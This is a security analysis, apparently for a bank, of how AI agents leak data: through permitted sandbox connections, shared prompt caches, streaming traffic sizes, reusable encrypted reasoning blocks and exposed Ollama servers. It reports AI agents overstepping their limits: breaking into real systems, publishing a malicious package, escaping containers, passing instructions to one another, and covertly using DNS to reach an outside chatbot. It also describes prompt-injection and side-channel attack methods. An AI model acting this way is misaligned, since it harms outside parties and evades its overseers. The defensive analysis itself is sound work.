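These agents had internet access without breaking out of a sandbox or misusing a package server. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that helped run the tests had left the internet available. Claude mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise. It got into them by simple means such as weak passwords, and it picked one company because the name matched a fictional one in the test. In the worst case, it published a malicious package on the public site for Python libraries. The site's scanners removed the package after about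 an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is weak evidence about ordinary work because Anthropic had told the model to attack. The failure is still useful for a bank to know about. Nobody had tested whether the sandbox was closed, although a single attempt to load a public web page from inside would have shown that it wasn't. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls the similar conduct in AISI's challenge "genie behavior."

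### Separate sandboxes with a shared service

Green asks whether sandboxing can contain agents at all. OpenAI had isolated its agents in separate containers, but they still influenced each other through the package server. One agent left instructions there, and another read them and changed what it did. Green sees in this the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. The halves are a text that takes control of the agent that reads it and an agent that will pass the text on.

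The argument also applies to shared channels other than Artifactory. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green replaces the package server with email, Slack or shared documents, and the research containers with different people's personal agents. Text could still travel between these agents even if each owner had a perfect sandbox. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, though Green knew of none outside a laboratory when he wrote in September 2026.

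At the bank, the payments team's agent and the customer-support agent might run in separate microVMs with separate passwords but both write to the ticketing system. A customer's complaint could contain hidden instructions that the support agent copies into a ticket. The payments agent, which has access that no customer has, then reads the ticket. If 100 agents can read and write in one system, there are 9,900 possible one-way channels between them (100 × 99), none of which appears in any sandbox's settings.

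The best reply is that OpenAI's agents weren't isolated. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, believes that an open-weight model from 2025 could have escaped with the right software around it, and that people were surprised only because they assumed "OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". Martin Alderson was struck by how poor the sandboxing was. He cites a second group of OpenAI's agents, whose designers blocked one type of web request and assumed that this would stop the agents from writing anything to the internet. On this view, a sandbox that comes with a password to a shared, writable server has a hole that engineers have long known how to close, by giving each agent a read-only copy of the packages or its own server.

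Ptacek probably underrates the agents, which found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. But the message board took no such skill, and a read-only server would have prevented it. More than 400 scientists took a middle position in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They accept that these incidents can be seen as a preventable lapse in ordinary security, and they ask developers to air-gap models with hacking skills by default. But they say the models' behaviour also has to become more predictable.

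The reply is sufficient for the package server, because an agent that downloads libraries doesn't need to leave messages for others. It works less well for agents whose job is to write to people and shared systems. The bank can't make its ticketing system read-only and still have agents file tickets. It can only treat whatever an agent reads there as untrusted text and limit what the agent may do after reading it. Air-gapping the bank's whole network wouldn't help, since the agents and the ticketing system are all inside it.

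### Approved destinations in finished products

Research environments are unusual, so flaws in commercial products better indicate what a bank would face. Several of these flaws have the same cause as OpenAI's incident, on a smaller scale.

Claude Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved sites, including Anthropic's own API, which the agent needs to reach its model. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that an attacker could use this connection to steal a user's files. In the attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address, so the data leaked even though, as Anthropic puts it, the sandbox "worked perfectly".

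Anthropic accepted the report and added the token check described earlier. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf, which closes a route like the one through Artifactory. Anthropic put the token check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the check, so the fix depends on the machine's other protections.

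Approving a domain therefore lets the agent use the domain's functions on every account it can log in to, not just the user's own. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes an agent with permissions that specified which address it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI proposes tying each permission to a person, an action, a resource and a condition. This takes far more work than listing domains, and the bank may not know every function it needs to restrict on an outside website.

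Parameter Labs found a related flaw in the ChatGPT feature that displays small web pages written by the model. These pages run in a restricted frame in the user's browser. A fault in another component let code in the frame affect the page around it, but OpenAI allowed scripts only from a few domains. One was YouTube, which has a function that an attacker could use to return their own script. Together, the two faults exposed the private data of any signed-in user who opened a malicious link. OpenAI fixed the problem and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison thought was rather low.

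*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR found a way around Vercel's firewall as well, in work published in October 2026. Code in the sandbox can present a specially made certificate to an approved server. While checking the certificate, the server contacts an address the attacker chose, and that request can carry data. The firewall doesn't block the request because it comes from the server, not the sandbox.

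AIR says Vercel told it a fix would take time because it wasn't yet clear how to build one. Vercel didn't immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, and AIR knew of no attack that had used the flaw. The flaw didn't involve Vercel's microVM. It is hard for Vercel to fix because it lies partly in how other companies' servers behave, and a firewall that blocks unapproved destinations can't easily stop an approved one from making its own connections.

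### Filters that let too much through

In other cases, the designers hadn't meant to permit the connection. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed an error in the network filter behind Claude Code's sandbox. If a user chose the strictest setting by approving no domains, the filter should have blocked everything, but it wasn't enforced, and code in the sandbox could contact any site. A one-line test would have revealed this simple programming mistake. Anthropic corrected it in the next release and published a notice.

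The code interpreter in AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, has a sandbox mode for running code without general internet access. The security company BeyondTrust found that code in this mode could still make name lookups, which, as described earlier, can carry data out. Amazon kept the lookups, saying they were intended behaviour, and added them to its documentation. It advised customers who need complete isolation to run the interpreter in a private network that they configure themselves.

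Amazon has a point, since some tasks in that mode need to find Amazon's own storage service by name. But its decision leaves customers to learn from the documentation that "sandbox" does not mean "no way out". Agents can also use such a gap without an attacker's help. According to Green, OpenAI caught an agent in September 2026 using name lookups to consult a chatbot on the internet, and paused training of its latest internal model as a result.

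### Files that trusted programs act on

Files can be a permitted connection, just as a network can. Coding agents must be able to write files in the project folder, and other programs on the developer's computer read those files. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven flaws that their company, Pillar Security, found in the coding tools Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

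In most of them, the agent stayed within its sandbox's limits but wrote something that a program outside later ran or trusted. For example, a code editor may run the project's copy of Python to check its version. If an agent has replaced that copy, the editor runs the agent's program with the developer's full rights. Trusting a project's settings was reasonable for decades, because a person wrote them and a colleague usually reviewed them. Now an attacker can supply them through a prompt injection in a library's documentation.

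| Product | Cause | Vendor's response | Would a virtual machine around the agent have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed anything its rules didn't forbid, including some risky macOS features | Google rated it hard to exploit | Yes |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker, which has wider rights on the computer | Fixed | Yes, with a separate copy of Docker inside |
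| Codex | A Git command on the list of safe commands could do more than read | OpenAI fixed it and paid a reward | Yes, if "safe" commands also ran inside |
| Cursor | The editor started a copy of Python that the agent had changed | Fixed | Only if the editor's helpers ran inside too |
| Cursor | The editor's Git feature obeyed settings that the agent had written | Fixed | Only if the editor's helpers ran inside too |
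| Cursor | Project settings could start commands outside the sandbox | Fixed | Only if the editor's helpers ran inside too |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Google rated it hard to exploit | Only if the editor's helpers ran inside too |

The last column is an inference from the causes that Cohen and colleagues give, not something they tested.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity ratings because the user first has to trust a malicious project or fall for a trick. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* adds that Google didn't patch the flaws. The attacks do need the user's cooperation, but developers often open strangers' projects, and Anthropic treated the similar flaws in Claude Code's start-up, described earlier, as worth fixing.

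Cortex, an agent from the data company Snowflake, had a flaw similar to the safe-command flaw in Codex. It let one common command run without approval, even though a user can embed other commands in it. Snowflake has fixed this. Willison doesn't trust lists of safe commands and would rather assume that an agent can do anything its process is allowed to do.

Pillar sells a product that tracks which programs act on files written by agents, so it gains from the conclusion that a sandbox isn't enough. But the fixes suggest that the flaws were real. If one of the bank's developers opens the repaired fee module in an editor outside the sandbox after the agent finishes, that editor may also read settings that the agent has changed.

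### Which failures a stronger virtual machine would have prevented

A stronger virtual machine would not have prevented the leaks through Cowork, Vercel's sandbox or AgentCore, or the error in Claude Code's filter. Cowork and Vercel already ran the agent's code in virtual machines, and the code did not break out of them. A stronger one would not have helped Anthropic's testers either, because they had left internet access open.

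A virtual machine would have prevented about three of Pillar's seven cases, in which the agent used the host's operating system, the host's copy of Docker or an exception for safe commands. The outcome of the other four depends on where the editor runs. If the editor ran on the host and shared the project folder with the virtual machine, the virtual machine would have stopped none of them. If the whole editor ran inside the virtual machine, the attacks would have succeeded but reached nothing outside it.

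At OpenAI, a microVM around each agent might have prevented the two container escapes on 9 July, and one around Artifactory would probably have stopped the kernel attack ten days later. Stopping that attack would have prevented the theft of OpenAI's cloud secrets from the Artifactory machine. The microVMs wouldn't have prevented the message board, the internet access or the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents needed only a connection to Artifactory for these, and OpenAI would have given the microVMs that connection too.

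These cases don't show what share of all leaks comes through permitted connections. Researchers can look for a careless allowlist in an afternoon, while finding an escape from a hardened microVM may take a team of specialists, so published reports will include more careless allowlists than microVM escapes. Attackers face the same difference in effort, which is a reason to expect them to try permitted connections first.

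The bank would therefore gain more from examining its connections than from replacing a sound virtual machine. For each service or folder the agent can reach, the bank needs to know whether the agent can write there, which people, programs or other agents read what it writes, and whether the service can contact the outside world itself. Checking Artifactory this way would have revealed all three risks before OpenAI ran any tests. However the bank configures the ticketing system, agents may still be able to write there and others may read what they write, so the agents that use it should hold as few secrets as possible.

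## What a hosted model's API reveals

The allowlist for an agent that uses a hosted model must include the connection to that model. Even if the bank has checked all its other connections, the provider keeps to the contract and nobody has tricked the agent, the provider receives the fee module, the failing test and the error message with the account number. Under some conditions, other customers and people watching the network can also learn something about the bank's requests. Until the summer of 2026, strangers could also read hidden reasoning that providers had encrypted.

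### What the provider holds

The provider's software normally has to read a request to answer it. The bank's contract limits how long the provider keeps the text, but a court can order the provider to keep it longer.

On 13 May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that its models reproduced their articles. Willison pointed out that the order covered temporary chats and API answers to paying customers, which OpenAI had until then kept for 30 days. OpenAI's chief operating officer called the order an "overreach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*, and the company appealed.

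In October, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty, with both sides' agreement. According to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, the cut-off was 26 September and some exceptions remained. OpenAI no longer had to keep any conversations from Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, but OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that the newspaper still wanted a set of other data from April to September. OpenAI could therefore have kept a London bank's logs for more than four months beyond the promised 30 days because of a dispute that didn't involve the bank.

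In November 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the decision in January 2026. OpenAI said the preservation order had not affected API customers with zero data retention. Zero data retention is therefore useful even to a bank that trusts its provider, because the provider can't hand over text it never stored.

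Breaches have exposed customers' data too. In March 2023, a bug in a software library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the bug. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries open to the internet. The entries included chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported the problem. In November 2025, an attacker stole the names and email addresses of some OpenAI API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. The attacker got no prompts, and OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

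Customers rarely find out when a provider's staff read their data. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors who rated conversations with Meta's chatbot had seen users' names, phone numbers and other personal details. Meta replied that it limits what contractors can see. Meta's chatbot is a consumer service. A business contract that forbids training on customers' data removes one of the main reasons for people to read it, but the provider can still review suspected misuse, as described earlier.

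### Why a familiar opening gets a faster answer

A technique that saves computation may let another customer find out whether somebody has sent a particular text, though it doesn't let them read the bank's prompts.

For each token in a prompt, the model calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When processing later tokens, the model uses the key to calculate how much weight to give that token, and the value supplies the information to be weighted. In the models behind chat and coding services, these numbers depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it. So if two requests begin with the same text, their keys and values are the same up to the first difference. The provider can store them in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them for the next request. Providers call this prompt caching.

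Coding agents benefit a lot from prompt caching because they resend their whole history at every step. Fahey (2026) notes in *CacheProbe* that OpenAI charged 90% less for cached input to its GPT-5 models. Caching the start of a prompt also shortens the wait for the first token, because the model must process the whole prompt before it can begin its answer.

That shorter wait can reveal what is in the cache. If each customer has a separate cache, customers can learn from a fast answer only that they sent the same text before. If everyone shares a cache, a fast answer to a text the attacker has never sent means somebody else sent it recently.

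Response times vary with the network and the load on the server, so a single fast answer proves little. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore compared many response times. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and recorded the time to the first token. The researchers also timed completely new random prompts, collecting 250 times of each kind in random order. No one else would have sent the same random letters, so any difference between the two sets of times had to come from the first account's prompt.

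The researchers compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time *t*, the test takes the share of repeated prompts answered within *t*, *F*ᵣ(*t*), and the same share for new prompts, *F*ₙ(*t*). Its result is the largest lead of the repeated prompts:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*ᵣ(*t*) − *F*ₙ(*t*)]

Without a shared cache, the chance of a lead of at least *D* is about e^(−2*D*²*nm*/(*n*+*m*)) for samples of *n* and *m* times, or e^(−250*D*²) with 250 of each. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if this chance was below one in 100 million, which requires *D* to be at least about 0.27. This means that at some time after the prompts were sent, the share of repeated prompts already answered had to be at least 27 percentage points higher than the share of new ones. This strict threshold makes a false alarm very unlikely, but the test can miss a weak effect.

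In September and October 2024, the researchers tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight. Seven of those shared the cache between unrelated customers. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, though only for a model that converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation stated. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, so these results are out of date. A negative result doesn't prove that a provider has no cache, since DeepSeek had one that didn't show in its response times.

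An attacker could use this method to check a guess but not, in practice, to read an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to extend a known opening one token at a time and couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Repeating the measurement didn't help, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess in the cache. Realistically, the bank would have been at risk from a rival who had obtained one of its confidential documents and wanted to know whether the bank was still using it.

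Timing can also expose the provider's own information. The timing of OpenAI's search model revealed which of two basic designs it used, a detail OpenAI had never published.

### Gateways that merge their customers

Many organisations reach models through a gateway, a service that offers models from several providers through one account. OpenRouter, one of the largest, reports 10 million users. A gateway often forwards all its customers' requests with its own credentials, so the provider treats them as one customer and they all share a cache.

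Fahey tested whether this undoes the separation that providers had introduced. Between 12 November and 8 December 2025, Fahey sent random prompts to models from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks by three routes: directly, through OpenRouter with OpenRouter's credentials, and through OpenRouter with each customer's own credentials. With direct access, one account never benefited from another's cached prompt. With OpenRouter's credentials, Groq reported cached text for every prompt that a different customer had already sent, and Fireworks answered such prompts measurably faster. OpenAI reported cached text for only 4.8% of such prompts. That is far below Fahey's planned threshold for a positive result, but it is hard to explain without some sharing, since the prompts were random. The leak disappeared when customers supplied their own credentials.

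Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey got no reply after granting access.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, looked for the point at which a gateway loses track of who sent a request. They didn't need to measure time, because providers now report how many tokens of each request came from the cache. Their test uses four requests from two customers, whom they call Alice and Bob:

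| Request | Cached tokens if Alice and Bob share a cache | Cached tokens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends a new random text | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sends the same text | 1,408 | 0 |
| Alice sends it again | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Bob sends a different random text | 0 | 0 |

The second request reveals the leak. The third shows that the cache was working, and the fourth shows that Bob doesn't get cached tokens for just any text. The counts come from tests with OpenAI's models.

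The researchers ran this test on five open-source gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. None gives each customer separate provider credentials by default. When customers shared credentials, Bob could detect Alice's prompt through all five, using either OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Organisations can run these gateways themselves, so the leak could also occur inside the bank. If all its teams used one gateway with one set of credentials, a trader who had the opening of a confidential takeover document could check whether the bank's advisers were working on it.

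Sun and colleagues also tested OpenRouter, using the 28 proprietary chat models that qualified from its rankings for the week to 1 August 2026. Twelve models, which accounted for a third of the traffic to the 28, leaked between accounts on at least one route. One didn't leak on the tested route, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four weren't tested. The researchers used only one pair of accounts, so their results show that the leak was still common nine months after Fahey's report but don't measure how often it affects a typical customer. As in Fahey's tests, the leak disappeared on the one route where they tried customers' own credentials.

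Coding agents make the attack easier because the vendor's text at the start of their requests is often public. Providers cache only openings above a minimum length, often 1,024 tokens, so an attacker would otherwise have to guess at least that much text. The 17 public openings that Sun and colleagues collected from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode were all longer than 1,024 tokens, so an attacker can copy the opening and guess only what follows.

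The exact token counts also brought the researchers closer to reading unknown text than Gu and colleagues had come. On one commercial service, they recovered an eight-word sequence sent from a second test account. They chose among only four known words at each position, so there were 4⁸, or 65,536, possible sequences. This took 258 requests, about half of them to check that the result came from the other account. They calculate that the same method would need 98,370 requests to recover eight words from a list of 2,048, and the text would have to stay in the cache and the gateway keep using the same route throughout. They found no service on which they could reliably recover arbitrary text.

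### What separate caches cost

The most thorough fix is a separate cache for every customer. Gu and colleagues expected this to add little cost because different people rarely send prompts with long identical openings. That assumption is doubtful for coding agents, because everyone who uses the same agent sends the same vendor instructions. When Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests, each preceded by typical agent instructions, separate caches raised the modelled cost to between 2.29 and 3.14 times the original.

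They propose sharing only the part known to be public and separating customers from the first private token onwards. In the same replay, this added only 1.7–2.5%. But none of the providers they tested offers customers a guaranteed way to mark where the private part begins. A gateway can instead give each customer a separate account area at the provider, but Anthropic allows only 100 of these per organisation, so a gateway with more than 100 customers has to make some of them share an area.

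Separation also slows answers down. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that it raised the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. On smaller models, the wait grew several-fold as the load rose.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) is one of two recent designs that try to avoid most of this slowdown by reacting only to suspicious use. It lets customers share cached prompt openings until the pattern of reuse looks like an attack, then separates only the openings involved. This allowed up to 70% more reuse than separating all customers and cut delays by up to 30%. The system also switches itself off when timing would reveal nothing. Pennas and colleagues found that cached and uncached answers are easiest to tell apart with large models, long shared openings and a lightly loaded server. On a busy server, time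 spent in the queue hides the difference.

Mirage relies on the attacker having to try many continuations of the same opening. Once too many have been tried on a sensitive opening, the system still uses the cache but delays the answer until an uncached one would have been ready. The server saves the computation, and the attacker sees no difference in speed. However, this hides only the timing, and Sun and colleagues read the leak from the reported token counts. A provider that adopted Mirage would also have to hide those counts and the discount that goes with them, and customers would notice the change on their bills.

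Without waiting for providers to adopt any of these designs, a bank can buy directly from the provider or supply its own credentials to the gateway, and give separate accounts to teams that must not learn about each other's work.

### What someone watching the network can infer

An internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same wireless network can record the size and timing of the bank's encrypted messages. The usual encryption methods add a fixed number of bytes to a message, so an observer can work out how long the original was.

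This matters for language models because most services stream their answers, sending each word or group of words as soon as the model produces it. The observer sees a long sequence of sizes and delays that depends on what the model wrote. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used the sizes to reconstruct many answers from services that sent one token at a time. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried only to tell whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, but their method also worked on some services that sent several tokens together.

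The two researchers, both at Microsoft, used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and delays alone, and tested each classifier on 20 versions of the question left out of its training.

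We can measure how well such a classifier works by its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and its recall, the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall. McDonald and Bar Or used the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would have scored about 50% here because almost half the recorded conversations were about the topic.

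The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, including ones from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. It scored 82–84% for Google's Gemini models and 71–78% for Amazon's Nova models. The Gemini models sent many tokens at a time, which may have lowered their scores, but the Nova models sent only one or two, so grouping tokens can't explain all the differences.

In real traffic, very few conversations would be about the chosen topic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected results for one relevant conversation for every 10,000 others. They calculated that for the same 17 models, an observer could catch 20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms.

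The experiment was too small to establish this. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900, by the calculation used earlier for escape attempts. At that rate, an observer would get about 2.6 false alarms for each relevant conversation in the traffic. If the observer caught only 20% of the relevant conversations, only 7% of those flagged would be relevant (0.2 divided by 2.8). McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection, but they found that their classifiers improved with more training data, and a government could collect far more than they did.

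All these measurements predate the providers' fixes. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a random amount of meaningless text to each message so that its size reveals less. On one model hosted by Microsoft, this reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk too low to matter in practice, although the reduction looks small. The projections partly support Microsoft's view. In the main test, with a score of 93.4% on the same model, the observer could still catch 5% of the relevant conversations without false alarms, but when it caught 10%, nearly 98 of every 100 flags were wrong.

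Grouping tokens protects most models well if the provider sends at least five at a time, though it did little for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Adding dummy messages also helps, but it takes two to three times as much traffic. A simpler option is for the bank to turn streaming off and receive each answer in one piece, since an agent that works unattended doesn't need to show its answer as the model writes it. An observer would then see only the answer's total size and the time it took.

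McDonald and Bar Or tested single questions, so their results don't show what an observer could learn from a coding agent's long exchanges. An observer would have little interest in the bank's overdraft-fee bug and would more likely target its legal department, because a run of questions about money laundering could reveal an investigation that the bank has to keep secret.

### Reasoning that comes back encrypted

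Leading providers withhold their models' reasoning because a competitor could train a model on it and because it may contain dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer. But the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so providers give it to the customer in the encrypted blocks described earlier. This saves the provider storage and works even if the customer has asked the provider to keep nothing.

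The encryption also protects each block of reasoning against changes, so the provider rejects a block if the customer alters even one character. In May 2026, Green tested whether providers would accept an unaltered block in a conversation it didn't come from. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both did, even when the block came from a different customer's account. In one trial, a made-up social security number from the reasoning in one account appeared in an answer given to another. Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers.

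Green could not reliably extract hidden text from the models, and presented the finding as a curiosity that someone else might develop. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the result. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation.

Green found a second leak that better encryption wouldn't fix. A model told never to reveal a secret may comply but still reason longer for one value of the secret than for another. A user who can write a prompt that causes this difference can infer the secret from the response time or the length of the encrypted block. Green recovered a short test secret this way.

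By August, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues had turned the first finding into a practical attack on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026). They collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had posted on GitHub and Hugging Face, often so that others could check their work, and recovered readable text from the 315,320 encrypted blocks in them. They had no originals to compare this text with, but in a separate test on programming problems, the recovered text was typically the same length as the reasoning the provider had billed for.

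Only 0.3% of the blocks contained sensitive data, but an average session had 47 blocks, and 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one sensitive item. The researchers report 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. They recovered 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and seven private keys from the sessions of real users, rather than from tests with invented people. A language model sorted the data, so the counts may include mistakes. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them.

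Some of the people who posted these sessions had probably tried to clean them first. In a separate count of 704 items from real users' sessions, 64 did not appear in the visible conversation. When users told the agent to remove confidential details, it sometimes listed them in its hidden reasoning to work out what to delete. The visible text was then clean, but the encrypted block held a new copy of the secrets that the user could not see or remove.

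A developer at the bank could make the same mistake by deleting the visible account number from the log of the overdraft-fee session and attaching the log to a public bug report. The number may still be in the encrypted reasoning. The redaction gateway described earlier wouldn't help, because it can't read the encrypted reasoning either.

The flaw harmed providers too, because it defeated the main purpose of the encryption. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that a competitor could have recovered the reasoning behind 10,000 answers for about $720, and could have taken the encrypted blocks from public logs without paying for the original answers. The flaw also let people read harmful details that a model had kept out of its answer.

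An attacker could also endanger customers by sharing a session that contained a prepared block with a hidden instruction. If somebody continued the session, the model treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning. In one demonstration, a user asked for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation, and the model wrote one that also uploaded the presentation to an outside server. A monitor that checked only the visible conversation for prompt injections would have missed the instruction. If the bank had run the script in a sandbox, an egress filter would still have blocked the upload.

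The providers took the second report more seriously than Green's. All of them acknowledged it, and by the time the researchers published, their attacks had stopped working. The main fix ties each block to the conversation and model that produced it, so the provider rejects it anywhere else. This makes it harder for customers to switch models or shorten the history mid-task, because the provider must still accept their legitimate blocks.

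Panfilov and colleagues warn that the reasoning remains only "semi-hidden". The model that continues the task has to read it, so anyone who finds a new way to make that model repeat it would bypass the encryption again. They advise people to delete encrypted reasoning before sharing a log, and to treat any secret in a log they have already posted as stolen. For the bank, that means replacing the credentials, since the fix doesn't protect text that somebody has already recovered.

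### Which defences would prevent these leaks

The entries below follow from how each leak works and assume that the defence itself holds.

| Leak | Sandbox around the agent's code | Model in-house | Hosted model in a trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court orders the provider to keep or hand over prompts | No | Yes, though a court can order the bank to hand over its own logs | Yes, if the approved software keeps no readable logs |
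| The provider's staff or an intruder read prompts | No | Yes, but the bank's own administrators and intruders remain a risk | Mostly, under the same condition |
| Other customers detect prompts through a shared cache | No | Yes, but the bank's teams may share a cache | Only if the software separates customers' caches |
| A network observer infers the topic | No | Yes, for observers outside the bank's network | No |
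| A posted log reveals encrypted reasoning | Only if it stops the agent from posting the log | Mostly, because the bank can read the reasoning and remove secrets before sharing | No, if the provider still returns the reasoning in blocks that work elsewhere |

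## Whether moving in-house reduces exposure, and what it costs

A bank that runs its own model avoids most of these API leaks, but it must secure, patch and pay for a new set of servers. People who favour hosted models expect most organisations to do this badly, and internet scans have found thousands of badly run servers.

### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama, the program that ran the models in Perot and Chen's demonstration, accepts requests only from its own computer by default, but it doesn't require a password. If the owner opens it to the network, anyone who can reach it can use its models and load new ones. Owners can open it by accident. Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Ollama's own Docker example makes the server reachable from other machines, and that a common Linux firewall tool doesn't block that access because Docker routes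 the traffic around it.

Counts of these open servers vary with the method. In September 2025, Cisco's Talos team found 1,139 in Shodan, a searchable database of scan results. The same month, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted about 10,600 by checking every port at each address, and about 1,500 of those responded to a harmless test prompt. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack) repeated Talos's search in April 2026 and found more than 25,000, though part of the rise probably came from better indexing.

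The largest count comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys that recorded 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. That total includes every server seen during the period, not the number open at any one time. Scanners saw 36% of the servers only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations.

SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the servers offered tool calling, but it overstates the danger by describing these servers as able to run code and contact other systems. Ollama's label means that a model can write tool calls, which the agent loop using the model then has to carry out. A stranger who finds such a server can use its model, but can reach the owner's tools only if the owner has also exposed the loop.

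Strangers find these servers. The security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, reading only their lists of installed models. According to Cornelißen, 54.8% of the lists contained signs of outside access, such as models loaded from unknown addresses or markers attackers leave to show that a server accepts commands. Some markers dated from June. On 55 servers, entry names referred to password files and similar targets, though this doesn't prove that anyone obtained them.

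In the same scan, 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud rather than locally. An employee who picks such a model sends the prompt off-premises. A listing doesn't show that anyone used the model. A bank can switch the cloud models off, but only if someone there knows they exist.

Outsiders find new servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and the decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks, roughly 1,100 per server per day. Most requests only checked what the servers offered, and about 6% of the visiting addresses ever asked a model to write anything.

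None of these scans shows what share of self-run model servers is open, because scans can't detect private ones. Many of the open servers belong to hobbyists. SentinelLABS places either 32% or 56% of open servers on telecom and home networks, depending on how it classifies them. A bank with a competent network team would probably keep its main model server off the internet, so the scans are more relevant to servers it has forgotten, such as a machine a developer rented for a week's test.

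Keeping a server private doesn't remove every risk. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports a flaw in one Windows set-up of NVIDIA's agent software. Because the local Ollama server didn't require a password, a web page open in the user's browser could have reached it and planted lasting instructions in a model. Logins are also rare on exposed servers. Only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI services required one at the web level in a September 2026 scan by Mysterium VPN, according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026).

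Hosted accounts have a similar problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes thieves who use stolen credentials to run models at the victim's expense, with bills reaching hundreds of thousands of dollars. A thief on the bank's own server can use up its capacity but can't run up an unlimited bill.

### Flaws in the software that runs models

A bank with hundreds of users would probably choose vLLM or SGLang over Ollama. vLLM and SGLang are open-source inference programs, which load a model and answer many requests at once. Both are young and change quickly, and researchers have found serious flaws in them.

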